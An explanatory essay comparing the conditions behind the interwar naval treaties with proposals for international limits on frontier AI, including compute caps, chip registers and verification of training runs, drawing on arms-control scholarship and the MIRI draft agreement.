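# The conditions behind the interwar naval treaties, compared with AI development

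## What the naval treaties limited and how advanced AI is built

Under the interwar naval treaties, the leading naval powers limited their largest warships between 1922 and 1936. The first and most important treaty was the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed on 6 February 1922. It ended a race to build battleships, and under it the three largest navies sank or broke up ships on which they had already spent large sums. Earlier attempts to limit armaments, at the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907, had failed, ending with resolutions that recommended further study.

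Companies and states are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and writers on AI have taken an interest in the naval treaties as a rare case of rival powers agreeing to stop building something each thought vital to its strength. Some see the 1922 treaty as a precedent. Others think its circumstances were so unusual, and so unlike those of AI, that it mainly shows how hard an agreement would be. Judging between these views requires knowing exactly what the naval powers limited and what could be limited in AI.

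### The building race and the American offer

A capital ship at the time was a battleship or a battlecruiser, which had similar guns but less armor and more speed. Navies measured their strength in these ships. In 1916 the United States adopted a program of ten battleships and six battlecruisers. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed more than fifty additional first-line vessels, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a short history for the US Navy. Congress balked, but work on the 1916 ships continued. Japan's parliament voted in 1920 for a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain still had the largest fleet, though many of its ships were nearing obsolescence. By 1921 it had funded four more battlecruisers, which the Americans called "new Hoods" after HMS Hood, the Royal Navy's largest warship. Tadashi Nakatani writes in the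 encyclopedia 1914-1918-online that Britain had to try to match the other two and could expect to finish third if the race continued.

On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington with a plan that listed, navy by navy, which ships to keep and which to scrap. In his speech, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* by Harding and Hughes (1921), he argued that nobody could regulate a building race while it continued, because "one program inevitably leads to another." He said building therefore had to stop at once, for at least ten years, and all the large navies had to make the sacrifice together. He based each navy's share on its existing strength, including ships still under construction, and measured a navy's overall strength by its capital-ship tonnage.

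Hughes proposed that the United States scrap fifteen new ships, which would have totaled 618,000 tons and had already cost more than $330 million, along with fifteen older ones of 227,740 tons. Some of the new ships were more than 80 percent complete. He asked Britain to give up the four new Hoods (172,000 tons) and nineteen older ships (411,375 tons). He asked Japan to give up seven new ships (289,100 tons), ten older ones (159,828 tons), and eight more that it had planned but not begun. The total was 1,878,043 tons. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*, the British weekly's response to the speech, counts 66 ships, leaving out the four Hoods although the tonnage includes them. Hughes left France and Italy for later because the war had disrupted their navies.

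### The terms of February 1922

Twelve weeks of negotiation changed the details of Hughes's plan more than its overall design. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on his scrapping list, and gave up the older *Settsu* instead. In return, the United States could finish two more ships of the *West Virginia* class and Britain could build two new ones, with both countries retiring older ships as the new ones entered service. Japanese naval officers had wanted 70 percent of American strength, but their delegation settled for 60 percent along with a freeze on fortifications across much of the Pacific. The freeze was part of a wider political settlement.

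The first row of the table gives Hughes's opening proposal. The figures in the other rows come from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from Foreign Relations of the United States.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tons to scrap under Hughes's offer | 845,740 | 583,375 | 448,928 | left for later | left for later |
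| Capital ships retained at signing | 18 | 22 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tons retained at signing | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 | 221,170 | 182,800 |
| Ceiling on replacement tonnage | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |

(The treaty lists some of the retained fleets in metric tons, which are 1.6 percent lighter than the 2,240-pound ton used elsewhere in it.)

The bottom row contains the tonnage ratio, 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. It set the size each fleet would reach as new ships replaced old ones, so Britain could start well above its ceiling and Japan a little below. Other accounts, such as Somogyi and Blanton's, often give 500,000 and 300,000 tons instead, but those figures match Hughes's proposal rather than the treaty.

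The treaty also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and to guns with a bore of no more than 16 inches. To weigh ships the same way, the powers agreed on "standard displacement," the weight of a vessel fully manned, armed and ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. For ships built after the treaty, a capital ship was any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. Carriers had separate and much lower ceilings. For other warships below the capital-ship threshold, the treaty set a maximum for each vessel but no total for each navy, because the powers could not agree on one.

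The building holiday ran for ten years from the day of Hughes's speech. During that time, the signatories could not lay down new capital ships, except for Britain's two, replacements for ships lost by accident, and some tonnage reserved for France and Italy. Afterwards, they could replace a capital ship only once it was twenty years old.

The powers agreed on physical steps and deadlines for disposing of the ships they had to give up. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force on 17 August 1923, the owner had to remove or destroy a ship's guns, the revolving parts of its turrets, its fire-control instruments, ammunition and radio, and then either its side armor and conning tower or its engines. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink the hull, break it up or convert it to a target. Each navy could keep two hulls as aircraft carriers. The treaty gives no total for the tonnage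 scrapped. Michael Krepon, an arms-control analyst writing in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), puts the final reductions at 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan, fairly close to what Hughes had asked for. Such totals depend on whether they include ships whose construction had not begun.

The signatories promised to tell one another when they authorized, laid down and completed each replacement ship, and to report its displacement and main dimensions, but they made no provision for inspectors. The limits also covered private shipyards, so nobody could build an oversize capital ship within a signatory's jurisdiction, even for a foreign customer. The United States undertook to call a conference about eight years later to consider what changes "technical and scientific developments" might require.

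The London Naval Treaty of 1930, reprinted by NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the building holiday through 1936 and committed the three largest navies to scrap or disarm nine more capital ships. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. Its ambassador, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to end the ratio system. The American secretary of state, Hull, pointed out in his *Statement of the Secretary of State* (1934) that the limits would stay in force until the end of 1936, when they lapsed.

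### How developers build advanced AI

Advanced AI also depends on heavy industrial equipment, but the product itself is a file of numbers.

AI developers use specialized chips that carry out vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia, an American company, designs the largest share of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. A data center is a building or campus that houses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, with the power, cooling and networking they need to work on a single job. The largest data centers draw as much electricity as a city.

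Developers use this hardware to train models. A model starts as a mathematical structure with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The computers gradually adjust these numbers until the model predicts its training data (text, computer code, images) well. Developers then train it further by rewarding it for completing tasks. The total amount of calculation used in training is called training compute. It is the closest AI equivalent to tonnage because it is a single quantity that tends to rise with the model's capabilities, though the match is much looser than between a ship's weight and its fighting power.

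Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same kinds of chips as training. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but a developer may serve millions of users at once or run thousands of copies on the same problem. How much a model can accomplish therefore depends partly on how many chips its owner has after training ends.

Researchers also keep finding methods that achieve the same capability with less computation, which is called algorithmic progress. Developers could therefore still produce more capable models under a fixed ceiling on training compute.

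Some developers keep a model's weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download, copy and run such an open-weight model, and the publisher has no practical way to recall it.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In late 2026 the strongest models available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and are some months behind.

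### The conditions credited for the naval agreement

Historians and participants have offered many reasons why the powers could agree in 1922. The ones that come up most often are these:

- Few states mattered. Roger Dingman, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, counts eight great powers with strong fleets in 1914 and only five great powers by 1921. Hughes told the delegates that the power to act lay with "a small group of nations," all of them in the room.
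- Capital ships were enormous and took years to build, in shipyards whose locations everyone knew, so that a rival had a fair chance of noticing a violation.
- Building them took armor plate and heavy guns, which only a limited number of works could produce.
- Governments were short of money. Somogyi and Blanton rank financial concerns first among the motives of the victorious powers.
- A battleship had no civilian use. Hughes declined to propose limits on naval aircraft for the opposite reason, that a navy could readily adapt them from commercial types.
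- Governments ordered and paid for the ships, and could cancel them.
- Voters were tired of war and of paying for armaments, above all in the United States.
- The powers managed to settle, or at least to put aside, their most pressing political disputes in the Pacific.

Any of these may have been an enabling condition, a circumstance that made agreement easier or possible. The term is loose, and the comparison with AI depends on how much each one contributed to agreement.

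A condition is *necessary* if agreement was impossible without it, and *sufficient* if it was enough on its own to bring agreement about. A *helpful* condition makes agreement more likely or easier to reach, but negotiators could have managed without it. For example, oxygen is necessary for a fire but not sufficient, while dry weather only helps.

Claims that a condition was sufficient are easier to test than claims that it was necessary, because a single failure with the condition present refutes them. The naval record includes such failures. In 1927 the same three naval powers met at Geneva, with the same yards and much the same means of watching one another, and could not agree on limits for smaller warships. By 1936 there were still three main navies and capital ships were no easier to hide than in 1922, yet the limits lapsed. So having few naval powers and ships that were hard to hide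 was not sufficient. Dingman points out that political leaders in the 1920s believed cutting arms spending would promote prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they had seen government spending, even on warships, revive growth. This fits the view that the wish to save money was a necessary condition, but doesn't prove it, because Japan's political aims had also changed over the same years.

It is harder to show from this history that any one condition was necessary. Nearly all the favorable conditions were present together in 1922, so it is impossible to tell from that success alone which of them the powers could have done without. Settling the question requires either a case where states agreed without the condition, or an argument from how the agreement worked that it would have failed without it. The answer also depends on the kind of agreement. Limiting tonnage requires something that can be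 weighed, but states might agree on conduct or on sharing information without it.

If AI lacks a condition that was necessary for any agreement, favorable conditions elsewhere will not make up for it. Negotiators may find a substitute for a condition that was only helpful, for instance by sending inspectors where the naval powers could rely on their own intelligence.

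## The case that AI lacks what made warships controllable

Some pessimists about AI arms control doubt that inspections can make up for what a state's own intelligence misses. Inspectors sent to check one thing also see others, so a government with secrets to protect may prefer an arms race to letting them in.

### Why states refuse to be watched

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman ask why states spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016 when rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome that their arming will produce and keep the money. They think the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat in secret, explains too little, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let its rival inspect it. They therefore try to explain why states so rarely allow inspections.

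They answer with a bargaining model. One state could arm. The other watches it and can respond by arming too, imposing sanctions or going to war. Alternatively they make a deal, in which the first state holds back and the second rewards it with better terms on whatever they are quarreling over. The deal survives only if cheating is a bad bet. With the symbols slightly simplified, the condition is:

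δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds in each period with probability λ, and success is worth G more to the state than getting caught. The left-hand side is what the state risks. S is the total the two sides save by avoiding an arms race, which is the most the rival could offer as a reward. The state loses this reward if its arming succeeds and becomes obvious, or if the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, which happens with probability τ. δ discounts the future.

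In an invented example, S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and δ is 0.99. If an attempt to arm has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the rival must detect about 33 percent of attempts to deter it. If the chance is 20 percent, that rises to about 87 percent. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer watching than one that takes years, as a battleship did.

Sometimes a state's own spies and satellites can detect enough to allow a deal without inspectors, which is called unilateral monitoring. Otherwise, the state that might arm has to open itself to inspection, which raises τ. If inspections had no side effects, the two sides could always reach some deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could grant enough access that its rival was certain to catch a violation.

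But an inspector who visits a base to look for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack it. With enough access, the rival may learn so much that it would do better to use the information than to keep the deal. So there is a minimum level of openness that the rival needs to trust the state, and a maximum that the state can allow and still be safe. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. The minimum rises when the weapon is small, quick to build or similar to something civilian, and the maximum falls when the state keeps other secrets in the same places.

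Iraq in the 1990s shows the problem at its worst. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had concealed those programs also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. An inspector with enough access to rule out hidden weapons would therefore also have learned how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons.

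Negotiators can sometimes find ways to check compliance without exposing the weapons a treaty permits. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it could not accept them on its own soil. The treaty it signed with the Soviet Union in 1987 allowed much narrower access. American negotiators had devised a sensor, for use at a Soviet missile plant, that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of the permitted ones.

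The naval powers never faced the trade-off with capital ships. The British Admiralty thought inspectors unnecessary for counting ships or measuring their guns, "since there can be no real doubt as to the facts in such matters." Battleships were "easy to define and hard to hide," as the political scientist Robert Farley writes in 19FortyFive's *Asia’s Arms Race*. When the talks turned to other forces, the Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how far Britain had let its stocks of war material run down. These records show that officials took the trade-off seriously, but not that Britain would have signed a wider treaty without it.

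### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. Almost every technology is dual use, with both civilian and military applications, so this alone cannot explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe look at two ways in which dual-use technologies differ.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military form of a technology from the civilian form. They assess it by four attributes:

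- **Physical characteristics.** A battleship's guns and armor set it apart from a freighter, while a microscopic organism looks the same whatever its owner intends.
- **Development pathways.** Some weapons need their own factories and methods. Enriched uranium for a bomb can come from the plant that makes reactor fuel.
- **Deployment patterns.** By the 1970s the superpowers kept their missiles in underground silos and launched their civilian rockets from large, well-known sites.
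- **Conversion speed.** The longer it takes to turn a civilian item into a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, because cheaper technologies spread more widely. Low distinguishability forces inspectors to look more closely, and high integration makes close inspection more damaging because it reveals more about other activities. For example, an inspector who checks a drone factory for armed drones may also learn about the country's other military drones and the power systems its companies sell abroad.

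The two dimensions give four combinations. Vaynman and Volpe tested them on 24 armament technologies, meant to cover every kind of weapon and weapon platform that modern states have used. Some technologies changed over time, so they counted 29 episodes.

| Zone | Easy to distinguish? | Highly integrated? | Expected result | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone | Yes | No | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
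| Detection constraint | No | No | Intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | 6 | Nuclear and chemical weapons |
| Disclosure constraint | Yes | Yes | Unilateral monitoring or restricted inspections | 16 | Warships, aircraft |
| Dead zone | No | Yes | Almost no acceptable agreement | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

The other three cases in the dead zone are motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of the five cases, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has no system for checking that states comply. Vaynman and Volpe regard it as a flawed agreement that supports their theory. They find strong support for the theory in 23 of the 29 episodes, moderate support in the biotechnology case, and neutral results in the remaining five.

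Space is the most persuasive case, because the technology changed while the two main rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence was confident that it could recognize a bomb in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such bombs and left each side to verify compliance through its own intelligence. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies and companies relied on satellites for many jobs. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration concluded that no one could verify a comprehensive ban without inspections, which would reveal too much. The first talks stalled in the same year that the two governments signed a treaty on ballistic missiles,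 and before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the invasion does not explain why they stalled.

The history of rockets is less clear. A proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to limits in the 1970s. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to the rockets themselves, as military and civilian models became more distinct. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better spy satellites. Which explanation is right matters for AI, because better sensors might make AI easier to monitor too, but nobody can count on military and civilian AI becoming more distinct on their own.

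The sample of five cases is also small, and the cases aren't equally informative. States discussed limits on cyber weapons, drones and anti-satellite weapons but failed to agree. Vaynman and Volpe report no talks on motor vehicles, a category that includes pickup trucks with mounted machine guns, so the absence of a treaty there may only mean that nobody wanted one. They also assigned the scores themselves, knowing how each case had turned out, although they published their criteria.

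### Where warships fit

Vaynman and Volpe rate warships high on both dimensions. They consider warships distinguishable because of their guns, armor and engines, because yards built them individually by methods unlike those for merchant ships, and because navies registered and deployed them separately. They consider warships highly integrated because metal ships did a wide range of work, from fishing and freight to blockades and amphibious landings. An inspector who entered a shipyard to measure a battleship might also have learned about many other vessels.

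The treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided this risk by requiring no inspectors. Intelligence services could tell a battleship from a liner and follow the battleship's construction for years. On this account, distinguishability made violations easier to spot and also let the powers do without the inspections that integration would have made dangerous.

The high score for integration comes from putting all metal ships in one category. Battleships had a narrow military role and no civilian one, so on their own they would arguably belong in the permissive zone. One reason to use the broader category is that the secrets inspectors might have learned were in the shipyards, which built more than battleships. Still, a technology's zone depends partly on how broadly one defines the technology, and this applies to AI too.

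### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI "will face insurmountable challenges." Whatever distinguishes a military AI system from a civilian one will probably be hidden in its code, so checking compliance would mean examining the system's inner workings. AI is also becoming part of many weapons and products, and a government that let a rival examine one system could expose others.

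Frontier AI largely lacks the attributes that made a battleship easy to recognize. Servers that run a military planning tool look like servers that run a shopping assistant. A developer can adapt one general-purpose model for either job with some further training or new instructions, whereas converting a ship took a shipyard. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* points out that arms control has traditionally relied on visible tests, quantities or use, but a bystander cannot see AI in use.

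Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what AI they possess. This requires less intrusion, but a state can respond only after the harm has happened. They have since offered another remedy in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues about AI that matches people across most tasks. They still place AI in the dead zone. Battleships were recognizable from the start, and Vaynman and Volpe propose that a cartel of leading states and companies make military AI recognizable too, using watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols.

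Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), are less pessimistic. They think success depends on how desirable and how feasible a limit is. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, meaning how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilizing it seems. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but states have kept them because they are more useful. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply, whether others can verify compliance, and how many countries must agree. Compliance can fail by accident. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, and both sides soon abandoned their restraint over bombing cities.

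AI has problems on both counts. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) attributes the rapidly growing American and Chinese investment in AI to its potential to amplify a state's power. And a rule against military "AI" would be about as vague as a nineteenth-century rule against industrialization. But the industrial powers did make rules for particular products of industry, such as submarines and gas. Many of those rules broke down in war, even though it was clear which weapons they covered. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the failures to how the weapons turned out to work. They consider a complete ban on military AI unworkable, but think states might be able to prohibit some uses.

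States could verify such a ban by inspecting software, but a government could update it after the inspectors left. They could also limit things that outsiders can see. To prevent swarms of small autonomous drones, for example, they could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile instead of only the nuclear-armed ones. States could also make rules for how uncrewed ships behave near other vessels. These ideas suit machines that fly or sail, but they are not much help with a frontier model running in a data center. Of Lamberth and Scharre's methods, only restricting computing hardware is likely to apply there.

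### How far the forecast reaches

Vaynman and Volpe hold politics constant to isolate the effect of technology, "all else being equal," and they say that technology does not determine outcomes. Such evidence can show that AI is harder to control than battleships were, but not that control is impossible, because governments that badly wanted an agreement might accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

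In Coe and Vaynman's model, S, the value of avoiding a race, grows with the damage a race would do, and a larger S means a deal can work with less detection. Two governments that both thought an AI race ruinous could therefore settle for weaker monitoring than two that merely found it expensive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), on the race to build AI far more capable than people, likewise concludes that control could succeed without an ideal balance between transparency and security. But G may also be very large. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to join even an agreement that did no more than warn its rival.

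The forecast also goes beyond the cases it is based on. Vaynman and Volpe studied weapons and the platforms that carry them. They left out components, support systems, means of production and technologies that enable or improve weapons, such as electricity. They describe AI as an enabling technology, but none of their 29 episodes is about one. They had good reason to exclude these technologies, because states gain little from jointly giving up engines or electricity, and counting the lack of treaties on them would have exaggerated the effect of technology. But the dataset therefore offers little evidence about an enabling technology that states do have strong reasons to restrain.

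The same online appendix suggests that AI would be hard to control through its hardware. Vaynman and Volpe give semiconductors and high-performance computers as examples of technologies they excluded, and score both as low in distinguishability and high in integration, which would put them in the dead zone. They describe this as a quick coding, and "semiconductors" is a very broad category that includes the chips in washing machines. A cluster of tens of thousands of advanced AI chips is easier to recognize, but it can switch between civilian and military work without looking any different from outside.

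How much this matters depends on what the agreement limits. Inspectors enforcing a ban on military AI would have to tell it from civilian AI. They would not need to if states instead limited all training above a certain amount of compute, whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility in a footnote on the interwar years. They write that the powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanized vehicles, civilian and military, and might then have been able to check compliance without inspectors. The civilian economy would have lost cars and trucks, and Coe and Vaynman leave deals of this kind outside their model. With AI, the loss to civilians would depend on where governments set the limit.

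Such a limit would still leave the problem of disclosure. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare their large training runs in advance. To confirm the size of a run, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. The monitor could also use these records to work out how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Better analytical tools would help it catch violations, but also extract more secrets from the same records, including old ones.

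Daley therefore places large AI clusters "uneasily between" missile silos and biotechnology. Daley's partial answer is "filterability," which means designing the monitoring to reveal as little as possible beyond whether the state is complying, and to let the inspected state check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) pursues a similar aim through security features in the chips. As Daley admits, it is still conjecture whether any such system would withstand a determined government.

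## The case that AI chips and data centers can be counted as warships were

A limit on all large training runs would spare inspectors from having to tell military AI from civilian AI. It would also shift control from the model, a file that anyone can copy, to the machines that produce it. People who favor this approach can accept most of the pessimists' points about software. They argue that developers still need a building full of costly equipment to make a frontier model, and that governments can count this equipment.

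The largest training runs of 2025 took around 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, enough to keep 100,000 specialized chips busy for about two months. These chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which draws about as much power as an average home. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) gives a speculative estimate that about three factories in the world make the main processors for AI chips. If that is right, inspectors could track new chips by monitoring what leaves those factories.

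### A draft agreement led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, makes the fullest version of this case. Its concern is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every mental task. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting progress toward superintelligence until researchers can build it safely, which they think could take decades (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

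The executive council would start with two members, the United States and China, and act only when both agreed. A technical body under it would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. Other countries would have a reason to join because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to nonmembers.

The central limit is on training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic):

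- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance, open its code and data to review, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train freely.
- Developers could train existing models further, but with no more than 10²³ FLOP.

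Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as a proxy. They deliberately set the upper limit low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times the limit, and the largest runs take about 500 times the limit. They cite the 1922 treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. Between 50 and 100 existing models exceed the upper limit. Their owners could keep using them, much as Britain kept HMS Hood, which at 41,200 tons was well over the limit for new ships, although model files don't age as ships do.

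Under separate rules for chips, any group with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Members would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Private owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Scher and colleagues again cite the 1922 naval treaty, which included inventories of ships and required members to report replacements.

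The figure of 16 comes from simple arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and a developer might get half of that in practice, so:

time in seconds = FLOP limit ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵)

Sixteen chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of a small undeclared cluster could do modest experiments but could hardly finish a banned run. But a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. A rival had years to notice a new battleship, whereas a developer could break the rule in an afternoon in an existing data center, and a rival could not detect the violation from a register of chips.

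The draft therefore calls for continuous checks on what the chips are doing. Inspectors would work on site, with tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. They could also have part of a declared job rerun to see whether the results match. Another method is to allow only slow connections between groups of chips. Chips in a training run constantly exchange updates to the model, while chips that answer users' questions communicate much less, so slow connections would make large training runs very inefficient but still let the chips answer questions. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

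Monitors would also follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could cap annual production to keep a member from stockpiling chips and then leaving. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Japan, by contrast, kept its fleet and shipyards when it withdrew from the naval treaty. Members could use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone who tried to build superintelligence, including another member.

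Members would look for secret projects by gathering their own intelligence, offering asylum to whistleblowers, and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice. The council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory, which is a serious gap in a plan designed for two governments that don't trust each other.

The table pairs each part of the draft with the naval condition it resembles. Apart from the two precedents already mentioned, these comparisons do not come from Scher and colleagues.

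| Provision | Purpose | Naval condition it would recreate |
|---|---|---|
| Council of the United States and China | Let the two leading states decide | Few states mattered |
| Cap on training compute | Stop more capable models without having to judge their abilities | Tonnage was a measurable quantity |
| Chips moved to declared sites | Make clusters easy to find, inspect and, in a crisis, destroy | Large hulls stood in known shipyards |
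| Tracking of chip production | Keep new chips from disappearing | Few works could make armor and heavy guns |
| Checks on chip use | Allow inference but not large training runs | A battleship had no civilian use |
| Limits on research | Stop developers from getting more out of the same compute | Tonnage tracked fighting power fairly closely |
| Intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections | Find secret projects | Rivals could watch each other without inspectors |
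| Surrender of chips on withdrawal | Keep a departing state from racing ahead | Ships took years to build |

### Counting the chips that already exist

In 1921 Hughes could list the rival fleets ship by ship, but no government could do the same for AI chips today. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements, including the MIRI draft, and divided enforcement into three jobs: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They judge the first two feasible even if an agreement has to cover fairly small clusters, because inspectors can shut down a declared site and only a handful of plants make the chips. Finding hidden chips is the first job to become impossible as clusters get smaller and harder to tell from ordinary buildings. It also gets less attention in the proposals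 than controlling declared sites.

The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them but identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies should be able to locate more. They would also have to deal with smuggling. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

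Small counting errors matter more with chips than they did with ships. An undetected 1 percent of the American tonnage ceiling would have been 5,250 tons, less than a sixth of one new battleship. One percent of the world's AI chips is about 200,000. About 2,000 of those, if they were as fast as H100s and linked in one building, could exceed the upper training limit in about six days. Scher and colleagues insist on finding old chips as well as tracking new ones because the risk depends on how many chips are unmonitored, even if they are a small share of the total.

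### Why the draft also limits research

Limits on chips would not stay effective for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years 16 H100s could do in about four weeks what would have taken them two years at the start.

They would therefore ban or closely monitor research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training spread across many small sites, on alternatives to machine learning, and on better AI chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers live and work, and place auditors in some organizations. In his 2025 talk, Scher called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

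Scher has since examined the problem in more detail in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which lists 28 possible verification methods, from rewards for whistleblowers to automated review of companies' code. The evidence on whether they would work is mixed. About half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used less computing power than 8 H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger clusters to learn which ones are worth using. There are also few relevant experts, perhaps tens of thousands. Scher guesses that a credible legal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

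The naval powers did nothing comparable. They left naval architects free to improve whatever fitted under the caps on ships and guns.

In a revised version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues list further drawbacks of their agreement. It would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, cause losses for industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will does not exist. They suggest starting with joint declarations and secure communication channels between the United States and China, then adding advance notice of large training runs, and finally limits.

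Other proposals ask for less than a halt. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty in which a compute threshold triggers oversight and audits. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Both would be easier to accept than a halt, but they would not stop a race as the naval building holiday did.

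### Chips, uranium and battleships

Scher and colleagues compare their checks on chip use to nuclear safeguards, under which a country may have nuclear material as long as inspectors can confirm that its use is peaceful. The blogger thedavidsj rejects the comparison in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can follow the uranium to the power station and don't have to check how households use the electricity. AI chips are themselves general-purpose and have countless legitimate users, so strict control over the chips would intrude on the privacy of all these people and businesses.

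thedavidsj, who reports a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical method that would catch only the dangerous uses and leave other users alone, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The post accepts some export controls and checks on who buys chips. Its larger fear is that whoever ran a much stricter system could use it to create a permanent dictatorship. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the current race is worse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people.

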